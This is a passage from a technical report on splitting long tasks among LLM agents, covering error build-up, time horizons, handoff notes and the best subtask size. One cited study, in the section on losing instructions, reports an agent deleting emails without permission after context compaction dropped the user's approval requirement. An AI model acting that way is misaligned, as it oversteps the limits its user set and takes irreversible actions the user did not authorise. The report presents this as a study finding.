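So this agent's chance of success falls to 50% at about 20 transactions, when it has used about 8,000 of the 131,072 tokens its context can hold. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing how much text a model can take in with how many dependent steps it can carry out. Here, the advertised capacity is about 16 times the useful length.

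### Errors that breed errors

The ledger curve could result from the longer context late in a run, from the agent's own mistakes building up in that context, or from both. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated these causes in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a similar but simpler task. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Since the researchers supplied the knowledge and the plan, any failure had to come from execution.

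Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on.

Sinha and colleagues then replaced the earlier answers in the model's history with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect, so length alone did them little harm. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell, even though the context stayed the same length. They call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that models learn to produce a likely continuation of the text, and after a series of mistakes another mistake is likely.

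This is stronger evidence that agents persist in their mistakes than the statistics in *Beyond pass@1*, because only the errors changed here. But the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Either their training had taught them to aim for the correct result, or they benefited from starting each turn without seeing their earlier reasoning. Removing the earlier history also helped the models that didn't reason, whereas telling them to check their own answers only partly solved the problem.

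It is unclear how much self-conditioning contributed to the ledger curve. gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers, but at the low setting Anchan and Sen used, it reasoned very little at first. A designer can test this by stopping a run at, say, transaction 60, correcting all the agent's earlier balances and letting it continue. If its accuracy recovers, errors in the history had lowered it, and correcting them may help as much as a fresh context. If it doesn't recover, the agent needs a shorter context.

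Reasoning also greatly extended how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and looked for the largest number of words whose values they could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage more than six. Among models that reasoned, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If errors were evenly spread, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps. But a model can add these values in any order, so the test is easier than a ledger in which some entries refer back to others.

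These models are all from 2025, and newer ones handle longer tasks on other tests. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) analysed attempts at an online collection of mathematical problems that call for programming, and measured each problem's length by the time its five fastest human solvers took. GPT-5 had an even chance of solving problems of about 34 minutes, and GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, had an even chance on problems of about 4.3 hours. The comparison is only approximate because the two models faced partly different problems and used different reasoning settings. A long problem also doesn't necessarily fill the context, so these figures reflect sustained work in general more than work in long contexts.

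### Why a curve does not transfer

A curve describes one model doing one kind of work under one set of limits, but designers are tempted to apply it more widely.

If the real task is too expensive to run many times, a shorter version whose steps still refer to earlier ones is a better substitute than a padded test, which puts filler in front of a question. Padded tests are tempting because they are easy to make, but a planner who looked only at the number of wrong answers gpt-oss-20b gave on them would have thought that one agent could handle a ledger of any length.

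The choice of model can affect the result more than any way of dividing the task. On the addition test, GPT-5 went 18 times as far as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The software around the model also matters. In Holmes and Schmitt's data, GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on 34-minute tasks when queried directly, and on tasks of about 86 minutes when run inside a more elaborate solving program. They caution that this was not a controlled comparison, because the number of attempts and the use of tools also varied.

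A tight token limit makes long contexts look worse if the model needs more reasoning there, as gpt-oss-20b did. A generous limit might flatten the curve, but the extra reasoning costs money and, if the software keeps it in the context, makes the context grow faster. The designer should therefore measure with the same token limit the finished agent will have.

### Time horizons as a first guess

A designer who hasn't measured anything yet can start from a published figure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of software task at which the model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure. A task's length is the typical time skilled people take to do it. The model attempts the tasks repeatedly, and METR fits a curve of the model's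 success against the logarithm of task length.

The hours measure how long a task takes a human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents usually finish several times faster. It also limits the measure to tasks whose parts are connected, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026, measured on new and harder tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months.

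Few designers would accept a subtask that fails half the time, so they need a horizon for a higher success rate. The simplest way to get one is to assume a constant hazard, meaning the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of the task. Its chance of completing a t-hour task is then 0.5^(t/27), and the longest task it completes with probability q is 27 × log₂(1/q) hours. The table shows the same calculation for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes.

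| Chance of success | Model with a 27-hour horizon | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 24 minutes | 2 minutes |

As with the ledger, dividing the work into shorter subtasks would not by itself improve the odds of finishing all of it. The table helps estimate how often an agent will correctly complete a single subtask of a given length.

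#### Is the hazard constant?

Ord has since abandoned the constant hazard rate suggested in the half-life analysis. The best recent support for it comes from Holmes and Schmitt, who sorted the Project Euler problems into six groups by length and fitted an exponential decline to the success rates of 22 combinations of model and settings. The median fit was good (R² of 0.92), but fits ranged from poor for GPT-5.1 (0.472) to almost perfect for GPT-5.4 (0.994). Their method somewhat favours a good fit because it excludes any group in which the model solved nothing, where success may have fallen faster than an exponential allows.

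METR's software tasks fit the assumption of a constant hazard less well. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's 80 per cent horizon for GPT-5 as 25 minutes, whereas the assumption gives 44. GPT-5 therefore failed short tasks more often than its 50 per cent horizon would suggest. If the curve had the same shape for a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 27 hours, that model's horizon would be about 4.9 hours at 80 per cent and 6 minutes at 99 per cent. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

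Results from repeated attempts at the same task are even harder to reconcile with a constant hazard. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt for about a third of tasks, failed on every attempt for about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six attempts per task. If success depended only on task length, all six would have the same result on roughly 3 to 7 per cent of these tasks, but they did on about two thirds. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 228 tasks and 26 models. Repeated attempts all had the same result in 83 per cent of cases, while a model in which each attempt fails independently, at a rate set by the task's length, predicts about 60 per cent.

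Differences between tasks therefore explain much of what looks like an effect of length. If a model fails the same two-hour task every time, the task probably contains something the model can't do, and cutting it into shorter pieces will only show which piece the model fails.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models. The estimate of 24 minutes at 99 per cent falls inside this range, where human time is a poor guide to difficulty.

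The horizons are also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By then METR's older tasks were too easy to separate the best models, which is less of a problem with the harder set. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the times people took on the tasks and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error alone would turn a horizon of 24 minutes into a range from 10 to 54 minutes. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of economically useful work, so a figure from well-specified software tasks may be far too optimistic for, say, a messy set of accounts.

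As a starting point for software work, a model with a 27-hour horizon could work on subtasks that would take a person a few hours if a reliable check follows, or a few minutes if nothing will catch a mistake. This is a guess to test on a first batch of real runs.

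## Measuring what is lost when work passes to a fresh agent

The degradation curve shows what an agent could gain from a shorter context. Before dividing a task, a designer also needs to know the handoff loss, which is the extra failure that comes from having a note instead of the full history, after subtracting the effect of context length. Comparing failure rates with and without a handoff doesn't isolate this loss, because a handoff removes information, which raises the failure rate, and also shortens the context, which lowers it.

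### The paired test

Anchan and Sen isolated the loss by running the same subtask twice. An agent worked through the first twelve transactions of a ledger and then did the next five in the same conversation. A fresh agent did the same five from a note written after the twelfth. They repeated this on 100 ledgers with three limits on the note's length.

The first agent had about 6,200 tokens in its context and got 5.2 per cent of the steps wrong, not counting fees. The fresh agents had about 1,600 tokens and, with the middle length of note, got 2.0 per cent wrong. According to the curve, shortening the context that much should have cut the failure rate to about 1.4 per cent. The difference between 2.0 and 1.4 per cent is the handoff loss.

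If S is the chance of getting every graded step in the subtask right, the loss is

h = ln(S with the history / S with the note) + the gain that the curve predicts from the shorter context

The predicted gain is also a logarithm, here 0.172. For the middle-length note the first term was −0.146, so h = −0.146 + 0.172 = 0.026. Anchan and Sen add a separate loss for notes that fail to carry the balance forward correctly. One in 100 middle-length notes failed this way, which adds 0.010. Because the losses are logarithms, they add up across handoffs. The last column below applies each loss to the 19 handoffs in a ledger of 100 transactions.

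| Average note length | Steps wrong after the handoff | Handoff loss, including balances | Factor by which 19 handoffs multiply the chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 tokens | 3.2% | 0.077 | 0.23 |
| 183 tokens | 2.0% | 0.036 | 0.50 |
| 255 tokens | 1.8% | 0.015 | 0.75 |

These estimates are much less certain than they look. Each row is based on about 440 graded steps, of which roughly 14, 9 and 8 failed, so the two longer notes differ by a single failure. For the middle note, the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so the true loss could be zero or five times the estimate. When Anchan and Sen counted whole subtasks instead of steps, the same runs gave an estimate of 0.067.

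The curve also starts slightly too low because the first few transactions are easier. It therefore overstates how well an agent should perform with a short context, and so overstates the handoff loss. Narrowing the interval to about ±0.03 would take roughly twenty times as much data, which would cost around $200 at this experiment's prices.

### What the note has to carry

On the ledger, a note with the balance, the open holds and the last twelve amounts is always enough, because no entry refers back further than that. The next agent needs the holds to process releases and the other amounts to process reversals. A later entry may reverse any recent deposit or withdrawal, and the agent writing the note can't know which. The agents' notes averaged only 255 tokens, even when 900 were allowed.

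*KVMem* (2026) gives a short argument that no summary is safe in general. If a summary leaves anything out, two different histories can produce the same summary. For example, two ledgers might differ only in whether transaction 9 held 1,250 or 2,150, and the note "one hold open" fits both. An agent that has only the summary can't reliably answer a later question that depends on the difference. Only someone who knows what later steps will need can rule out such a question.

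According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), summaries written without specific instructions tend to lose exact values, exceptions and fine distinctions first, while keeping the general picture. In a ledger, those details matter more than the general picture. A request for a note should therefore list the fields the note must contain, as Anchan and Sen's request did, and a program should copy any figures it can.

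If the planner already knows the next subtask, the writer of the handoff can keep what that subtask needs. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) describes compression methods that do this by ranking passages by their relevance to a question. But this can discard something that a later subtask needs. Keeping the material in files reduces that risk. In *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the agent working on a later subtask receives the earlier answers and references to the files produced, so it can open a file when it needs more than the answer.

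### How long the note should be

A longer note loses less information but takes up more of the next agent's context. Anchan and Sen's rule is to lengthen the note until the information saved by one more token equals the harm it does. They derive this rule for agents that do one step each. If each agent does m steps, the harm counts m times, because the agent rereads the note at every step.

On the ledger, each extra token of context adds about 0.000008 to the loss at each step, or 0.00004 over five steps. Lengthening the note from 137 to 183 tokens reduced the loss by 0.041, about 0.0009 per token. Lengthening it further to 255 tokens reduced the loss by another 0.021, about 0.0003 per token, which is still around seven times the loss each token adds over five steps. If those differences are real, even the longest notes were too short.

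The rule assumes that the benefit of each extra token shrinks smoothly, which may not be true. For example, a note with room for only eleven of the twelve amounts fails whenever an entry refers to the twelfth. In such cases, a note that is too long is safer than one that is too short, because 100 useless tokens would lower the chance of completing a five-step subtask by only about 0.4 per cent, while a missing amount makes a step impossible.

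### Notes written from other notes

The ledger is a favourable case because the writer only has to copy what it has read. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) studied agents that first have to work out what to write, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. An agent plays one "life" at a time and scores up to five marks for how far it gets. Each life starts from a different position, so only knowing the rules helps, not memorising a route. A 300-character note can state all the rules of any of the games, and agents given such a note nearly always win.

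Liu compared one agent that played eight lives and remembered them all with a chain of eight agents that played one life each and passed on a 300-character note. All six models learned less in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had after four lives. Two variations on the chain show where the loss arises. These are the scores of one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, over lives five to eight on the ten games where it lost most:

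| What the next agent receives | What the writer of the note could read | Average marks |
|---|---|---|
| A note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note | The record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| The record of every life so far | No note | 4.29 |
| Everything (the same agent continues) | No note | 4.24 |

Changing the agent did not lower the score. Compressing the record into one note lowered it by 0.82 marks, and writing each note from the previous one lowered it by another 1.82. Picking the ten worst games exaggerates the effect, but the effect also appears across all 56 games, where access to the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost. For a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, writing the first note lowered the score about as much as repeatedly rewriting it.

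Liu attributes the loss to observations that may make sense only beside others from later lives. The first writer doesn't see why such an observation matters and leaves it out, so nobody can connect it to the later ones. This fits the finding that GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing in games it could solve within two lives. Asking the writer to separate what was confirmed, ruled out and still open didn't help, but notes of 1,500 characters raised the score from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because they had room for observations not yet explained.

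Even on the ledger, most of a note is copied from an earlier note. An agent that does five transactions has seen only five of the last twelve amounts and must copy the other seven. The paired test did not measure the effect of this copying, because the agent that wrote the note had seen all twelve amounts. In the full runs, fresh agents got 3.3 to 3.4 per cent of steps wrong, compared with 2.0 per cent in the paired test. Repeated copying could explain the difference, although the 2.0 per cent figure is based on only nine failures. A designer can check by repeating the paired test after the tenth handoff.

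Handoffs can also introduce errors. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) checked summaries for entries unsupported by their sources. The share of these entries was highest in the first summary and fell in later ones, but partly because the earlier summaries had become sources. An invented entry can therefore look supported after the next handoff.

The remedy is to keep the full record outside the working context and write every note from that record. The writer then has to read a long text, but the executor doesn't. For the ledger, a program could extract the last twelve amounts from a file without error.

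### Losing instructions and repeating work

A note can record the state of the work accurately and still omit the conditions under which the agent may act. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they approved. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of those sessions, and in 28 of the 30 the summary had omitted the instruction.

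In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted similar constraints into long conversations, and the summaries kept 17 per cent of them on average. Two of the three sets of conversations were made by joining shorter ones on similar topics, so the constraints may have been easier to overlook than in one continuous session. But with constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks, no method kept more than 28.6 per cent. The researchers then had a small model read only the user's messages and keep a separate list of constraints, which preserved over 90 per cent of them. A designer can copy this approach with little effort by passing on the user's instructions word for word.

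The amount of text before the handoff also affects how much is lost. On one set of tool-using conversations, summaries kept about 90 per cent of the constraints when the context was 10,000 tokens long, and a smaller share as it grew towards 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length. Handoff loss may therefore rise with the size of the subtask, and a figure measured after twelve short transactions may be too low for an agent that has worked for hours.

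The form of the note also makes a difference. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 take over 739 invented tasks from another model. It met every requirement on 57.9 per cent of the tasks when given the full history, 52.1 per cent when given a note with separate headings for facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work, and 42.8 per cent when given a prose summary no longer than that note. The prose summary did slightly worse than passing on just the latest messages. These differences aren't handoff losses in the strict sense, because they still include any effect of context length.

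When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the correct state of the task directly, it met every requirement on 85.3 per cent of tasks. A very good note can therefore beat the full history, from which the agent still has to work out the current state. But a correct note doesn't guarantee a correct next step. In one task, two models repeated an address change that their notes recorded as finished.

Some of the loss shows up as extra work rather than failure. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents at 181 points and had new agents continue from the same files. When a Qwen model took over with only the files, it solved 46.4 per cent of tasks, and the typical run took 99 recorded events (actions and their results). With a written summary, it solved 51.4 per cent in 53 events, and with the complete log of earlier work, it solved 52.5 per cent in 41 events. The files preserved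 most of what the new agent needed to succeed, but without a summary it took nearly twice as many events because it had to rediscover the rest.

In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (Liu, 2026), dropping old messages from the context tripled the number of times GPT-5.5 looked information up, from 21 to 64 per task, while its completion rate barely changed (80 and 85 per cent). The agent could recover because the information was still available and it had enough turns left to look it up. Lookups did not increase in a second environment, where the agent could see the relevant state directly. A paired test should therefore record tool calls and tokens as well as failures.

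### Reports that pass up a tree

In a chain, each agent passes a note to the next. When subagents work in parallel, they report to the agent that started them, which may in turn report to another agent. A tier is a level at which an agent condenses what it receives. If a single agent reads all the findings and writes the answer, there is one tier.

He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, models how many findings survive the journey to the top. An agent that receives b items keeps each one with probability C × b^(−δ). C is the chance that it keeps an item that arrives alone, and δ measures how quickly that chance falls as more items compete for attention. Every tier below the top also needs a written brief, which the subagent understands with probability μ. If N findings enter at the bottom of a tree with k tiers, the number that reach the final answer is

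Y = C^k μ^(k−1) N^(1−δ)

A single agent can read all 100 findings, or ten subagents can read ten each and send their reports to a top agent. With the second tier, a finding must be retained twice, and the probability of that is 10^(−δ) × 10^(−δ) = 100^(−δ), the same as with one tier. The smaller contexts therefore bring no gain in this model, and the second tier adds another chance to drop the finding and another brief that an agent could misunderstand.

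#### Where the three constants come from

C is measured from the logs of research agents searching the web. A search result counts as carried forward if the agent's next message or tool call includes the result's address or the distinctive words of its title. About 550 searches returned exactly one result, and the agents carried it forward 57.1 per cent of the time, so C = 0.571.

The estimate of δ is based on whether agents ever opened each of 98,768 web addresses in 600 research runs. The analysis compares only addresses that had about the same number of later chances to be opened. Among those with six to twelve chances left, agents opened 11.5 per cent of addresses that arrived when the context held 5 to 15 addresses, and 3.0 per cent of those that arrived when it held more than 250. The fitted value of δ is 0.34.

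The estimate of μ comes from 1,012 runs of multi-agent systems in which annotators marked whether the agents misunderstood one another. Runs with more handoffs had more misunderstandings. After allowing for each system's base rate, the fit gives μ = 0.939, so about one brief in sixteen goes wrong. Only two of the five systems varied enough in their number of handoffs to be informative, and most of the evidence came from one of them.

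With these constants, about 12 of 100 findings reach the answer through one tier, and about 6 through two.

#### The case for a second tier

The argument in favour of tiers concerns errors. A subagent's context disappears when it finishes, but the top agent's lasts for the whole task, so a mistake that gets into it stays there. If each item that the top agent reads is wrong with probability ε, the chance that its context contains no error is (1 − ε)^(N^(1/k)). The table applies this to 100 findings with ε = 0.02, and multiplies the two results together as the model does:

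| Tiers | Findings that reach the answer | Chance that the top agent reads no error | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 0.13 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 0.82 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.91 | 3.1 |

Two tiers come out best, and even a million findings would call for only four. But the calculation assumes that a report based on ten findings is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. If errors pass up uncorrected, as they did from the workers in Santos's VAT experiment, a second tier protects the top agent much less. The product also assumes that a single error ruins the whole answer, which He acknowledges is too harsh.

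Splitting long contexts also saves money. In logs of coding agents, the number of tokens read grew roughly as the number of rounds to the power 1.39, so long contexts are disproportionately expensive. A two-tier system can process about 1,040 findings for what one agent spends on 403, and each arrangement then delivers about 30 findings to the answer. On larger jobs, two tiers deliver more for the same money.

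The threshold is only a rough guide. It would be 246 tool results without the loss from misunderstood briefs, and it ranges from 294 to 570 depending on how that loss is estimated. Few tasks come near it. The median session had 22 tool results in Claude Code and 40 in Codex.

#### Does 57 per cent measure a loss?

Many search results are irrelevant, and the model counts them as lost findings even when the agent is right to ignore them. This also affects δ, because late in a run the agent may leave new sources unopened when it already has its answer. Comparing sources with similar numbers of chances left only partly corrects for this.

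Counting names is also a crude test of whether information survived. An agent can use a fact without mentioning its source, which makes C too low, or name a page only to reject it, which makes C too high.

The formula doesn't fit its own data very well either. It predicts that agents carry forward 26 per cent of results when a search returns ten, but they carried forward 35 per cent, and the share stayed at about a third for searches that returned up to 41. Using 35 per cent for both tiers of the example raises the two-tier total from 6 findings to about 12, which removes the advantage of one tier. He attributes the mismatch to agents losing little when results arrive and more as the context fills up. If so, a subagent that reports promptly may avoid much of the loss that the model predicts.

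All the data on C and δ come from one design of research agent, and other kinds of report lose far less. In Anchan and Sen's paired test, the notes carried the balance forward correctly 299 times out of 300. GPT-5 answered 96.5 per cent of the problems correctly in the share-trading task that Jwalapuram and colleagues divided by hand, which it could not have done if 43 per cent of the subagents' results had been lost when they reported back. Those subagents lost less because they returned specific figures that the next stage required, whereas a research agent decides what is worth mentioning.

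To estimate C for another system, a designer can use tasks with known answers, list the facts each answer needs, and count how many of the listed facts that a subagent found also appear in its report. If nearly all of them do, adding a second tier does little harm beyond an occasional misunderstood brief.

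## Calculating a subtask size from the two measurements

Anchan and Sen put the degradation curve and the handoff loss on the same scale, so a designer can add the two for any subtask size and pick the size with the smallest total.

### The model

If a step fails with probability ε when the context holds c tokens, its loss is g(c) = −ln(1 − ε). A step that fails 1 per cent of the time has a loss of 0.01, and one that fails 19 per cent of the time has a loss of 0.21. Step losses add up, as handoff losses do, and a chain with a total loss of G succeeds with probability e^(−G).

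The ledger needs these values, which Anchan and Sen chose as plausible examples before measuring anything:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| c₀ | tokens of instructions, which every agent reads | 1,000 |
| k | tokens that each step adds to the context | 400 |
| s | tokens in a handoff note | 300 |
| h | handoff loss | 0.02 |
| g(c) | loss of one step with c tokens in the context | 0.002 + 0.000005c |

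The curve here is a straight line, and its slope, written λ, is 0.000005 per token.

At step t, a single agent has c₀ + kt tokens in its context. Its total loss over L steps is

G(single) = Σ g(c₀ + kt), for t from 1 to L

In a divided system, the first agent does m steps in the same way. Each later agent starts from a note, so it has c₀ + s + ki tokens at its own i-th step, and each handoff adds h. If m divides L exactly,

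G(divided) = Σ g(c₀ + ki) + (L/m − 1) × [Σ g(c₀ + s + ki) + h], for i from 1 to m

Dividing the task pays when the second total is smaller than the first.

The model assumes that every step must be right and that, for a given context length and reasoning budget, steps fail independently. It also assumes that a longer context never makes a step more reliable, that every step adds the same amount of text, and that both systems get the same reasoning budget per step. Finally, it assumes that every handoff has the same effect, h, whatever the subtask size, m. This last assumption is the weakest, because an agent that has read more has more information it could omit from its handoff note. If h changes with m, the designer has to measure h at several subtask sizes and compare the totals directly.

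### When dividing starts to pay

Take the simplest division first, with a fresh agent for every step. At step t the single agent has k(t − 1) − s more tokens in its context than a fresh agent would, so its extra loss at that step is λ(k(t − 1) − s). Adding this up from step 2 to step L and subtracting L − 1 handoffs gives the advantage of dividing:

(L − 1) × (λkL/2 − λs − h)

This is positive when

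L > 2(h + λs)/(λk)

For the ledger, the right-hand side is 2 × (0.02 + 0.0015)/0.002 = 21.5, so a chain of single-transaction agents beats one agent when there are 22 or more transactions.

Splitting a ledger shorter than 22 transactions can still help if each subtask covers several transactions, because larger subtasks need fewer handoffs. For subtasks of m steps, the same algebra gives L > 2(h/m + λs)/(λk), a threshold of 5.5 when m = 5. On a ledger of 20 transactions, one agent succeeds 57 per cent of the time, twenty single-transaction agents 56 per cent, and four agents with five transactions each 71 per cent.

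### The best size for a long task

In a long task, the part of the loss per step that depends on m is

λkm/2 + h/m

The first term is the harm from the text that builds up within a subtask, and the second is one handoff shared among m steps. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

m* = √(2h/(λk))

For the ledger, m* = √(0.04/0.002) = 4.47, so each agent should do four or five transactions. At that size, the harm from the subtask's own accumulated text adds up to exactly one handoff loss. The formulas above give these results for 100 transactions:

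| Steps per subtask | Handoffs | Chance that the whole ledger is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 49 | 11.9% |
| 4 | 24 | 16.1% |
| 5 | 19 | 16.2% |
| 10 | 9 | 12.1% |
| 20 | 4 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.002% |

Making a subtask half or twice the best size raises the part of the loss that depends on size by only a quarter, so it hardly matters whether an agent does four transactions or five. Doing twenty would raise that loss much more. Even at the best size, the chain fails five times out of six, because a fresh agent with a short context still gets about 1 per cent of transactions wrong.

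Changing h and λ shows how far the answer moves:

| Handoff loss h | Slope λ per token | h/λ, in tokens | Single-step agents win from | Best size m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.000005 | 1,000 | 7 steps | 2.2 |
| 0.02 | 0.000005 | 4,000 | 22 steps | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.000005 | 10,000 | 52 steps | 7.1 |
| 0.08 | 0.000005 | 16,000 | 82 steps | 8.9 |
| 0.02 | 0.00000125 | 16,000 | 82 steps | 8.9 |

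The best size depends on h and λ only through their ratio, h/λ, which is why the last two rows agree. This ratio is the amount of extra context that harms one step as much as a handoff does. Because of the square root, quadrupling the handoff loss only doubles the best size. Larger steps reduce the best size. If each step added 2,000 tokens, as a step that reads web pages might, the best size would fall from 4.5 to 2.

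The values measured on the real ledger give nearly the same answer as the invented ones. With a slope of about 0.000008 at short lengths and a handoff loss of 0.036, the formula gives a best size of 4.8 transactions. But the handoff loss is very uncertain. The top of its interval, 0.18, would make the best size about 11, while a loss of zero would make it 1. A loss of 0.18 is hard to believe, because nineteen such handoffs would by themselves limit success on the longest ledgers to about 3 per cent, and the real chain did better.

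### Curves and tasks that the formula does not fit

If the curve is flat, λ is zero and m* is infinite, so the agent should never divide the task just to shorten the context. If the curve rises a little and then levels off, the agent should compare h with the total loss that a fresh agent avoids over its whole subtask. In an example from Anchan and Sen, a single agent's loss per step never rises more than 0.163 above a fresh agent's, while each handoff adds a loss of 0.204. Handing off after every step therefore always gives a higher total loss than using a single agent. A five-step subtask also needs only one handoff, but it avoids some of the extra loss on each of its steps, so five-step subtasks give a lower total loss than a single agent on any task of 12 steps or more.

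Some curves stay flat up to a certain length, called the knee, and then climb. A handoff gains nothing below the knee, so each agent should take as many steps as fit under it. Anchan and Sen's best fit put the knee near 27,000 tokens in the padded test when a missing answer line counted as a failure. At 400 tokens a step, a single agent reaches the knee at step 67. With a handoff loss of 0.02, single-step agents would outperform the single agent only from step 103, but a chain of agents that each stop just short of the knee would do much better.

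The data barely determine where that knee is, so stopping early is safer. With the same values, stopping ten steps before the knee adds about 0.00005 to the loss per step, because it requires slightly more handoffs. Running ten steps past it adds about 0.002, roughly forty times as much.

The formula can also mislead on short tasks, where the pieces don't come out even. Anchan and Sen work through a task of four steps with g(c) = 0.01c, one token added per step, no instructions or note to read, and a handoff loss of 0.044. The formula gives a best size of 2.97, but these are the actual totals:

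| Steps per subtask | Total loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.172 |
| 2 | 0.104 |
| 3, then 1 | 0.114 |
| 4 | 0.100 |

Rounding to three would leave one step over, which would need its own handoff. The best choice is to leave the task whole. For any task shorter than a few multiples of m*, calculating the totals for each possible size is better than using the square root.

### The test on real ledgers

Anchan and Sen ran a single agent and a chain with five transactions per agent on the same 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. They also calculated both success rates from the measured handoff loss and the measured curve, without fitting a straight line to the curve. The calculation did not use the chain's results. In the first four columns of results, success means that every transaction except fees was right and every note carried the balance forward correctly.

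| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Chain, predicted | Chain, observed | Exact final balance, single agent and chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% | 49% and 64% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% | 4% and 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% | 0% and 10% |

The chain beat the single agent at every length, and the predictions were off by at most nine percentage points. The single agent had almost no chance at 100 transactions, so predicting the chain's success rate was more impressive than predicting that it would win. The result is still weaker than a forecast made in advance, because Anchan and Sen settled the details of the calculation after all the runs had finished. With their alternative estimate of the handoff loss, 0.067, the predictions for the chain become 55, 20 and 4 per cent. These still predict the right winner, but the first is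 14 points too low.

The chain also wrote more tokens than the single agent on the shorter ledgers, twice as many at 20 transactions and 4,797 against 2,873 at 50. At 100 the two were almost equal (10,195 and 10,046), because the single agent reasoned at greater length as its context filled. Extra computation could therefore explain the chain's lead at 20 and 50, but it probably doesn't. On the shortest ledgers, the single agent used only about 40 of its 512 tokens per transaction. The chain also stayed ahead on ledgers where neither system hit the limit, by 65 to 49 per cent at 20 transactions and 16 to 2 per cent at 50. At 100, only 12 such ledgers remained, too few for a reliable comparison.

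The calculation put the crossover for runs of five at 10 transactions, with a range of 6 to 27 when Anchan and Sen resampled the data. They tested no ledgers shorter than 20 transactions, so the model's prediction that a single agent does better on short ledgers remains unconfirmed. The results support using the two measurements to decide whether to divide a task, but the square-root formula is still untested because they tried only one subtask size.

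### Why one agent should never lose, and does

Two groups have proved that a team of agents can't beat one agent with the same information. The first proof is by Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Suppose C is everything in the single agent's context and M is the message that one member of a team passes to the next. The team writes M from C, so by the data processing inequality from information theory, M can't contain more information about the right answer than C does. An agent with all of C could also write M itself and then do exactly what the second agent would have done, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the team's.

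Tran and Kiela compared the two designs on questions that need several facts in sequence, using four models and equal limits on reasoning tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8 per cent and a chain of agents 37.9; with 10,000, they averaged 42.6 and 38.7. The chain led only at a limit of 100 tokens, which left hardly any room to reason. At the highest limit, teams whose members debated or worked in parallel roles came within a point of the single agent.

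Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a more general version. They show that no loop-free network of agents can beat a single ideal decision maker who sees all the same evidence. Their experiment shows how much a bad handoff can reduce accuracy. GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7 per cent of 200 multiple-choice questions correctly by itself, 41.2 per cent in a relay of two agents and 22.5 per cent in a relay of five, which is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. But only the first agent saw the question, and each later agent had to work from the previous agent's prose. The loss from the first handoff was about 0.79 on the log scale, some twenty times the loss from the ledger's middle-length note. In Anchan and Sen's model every agent reads the task instructions, and few designers would leave them out.

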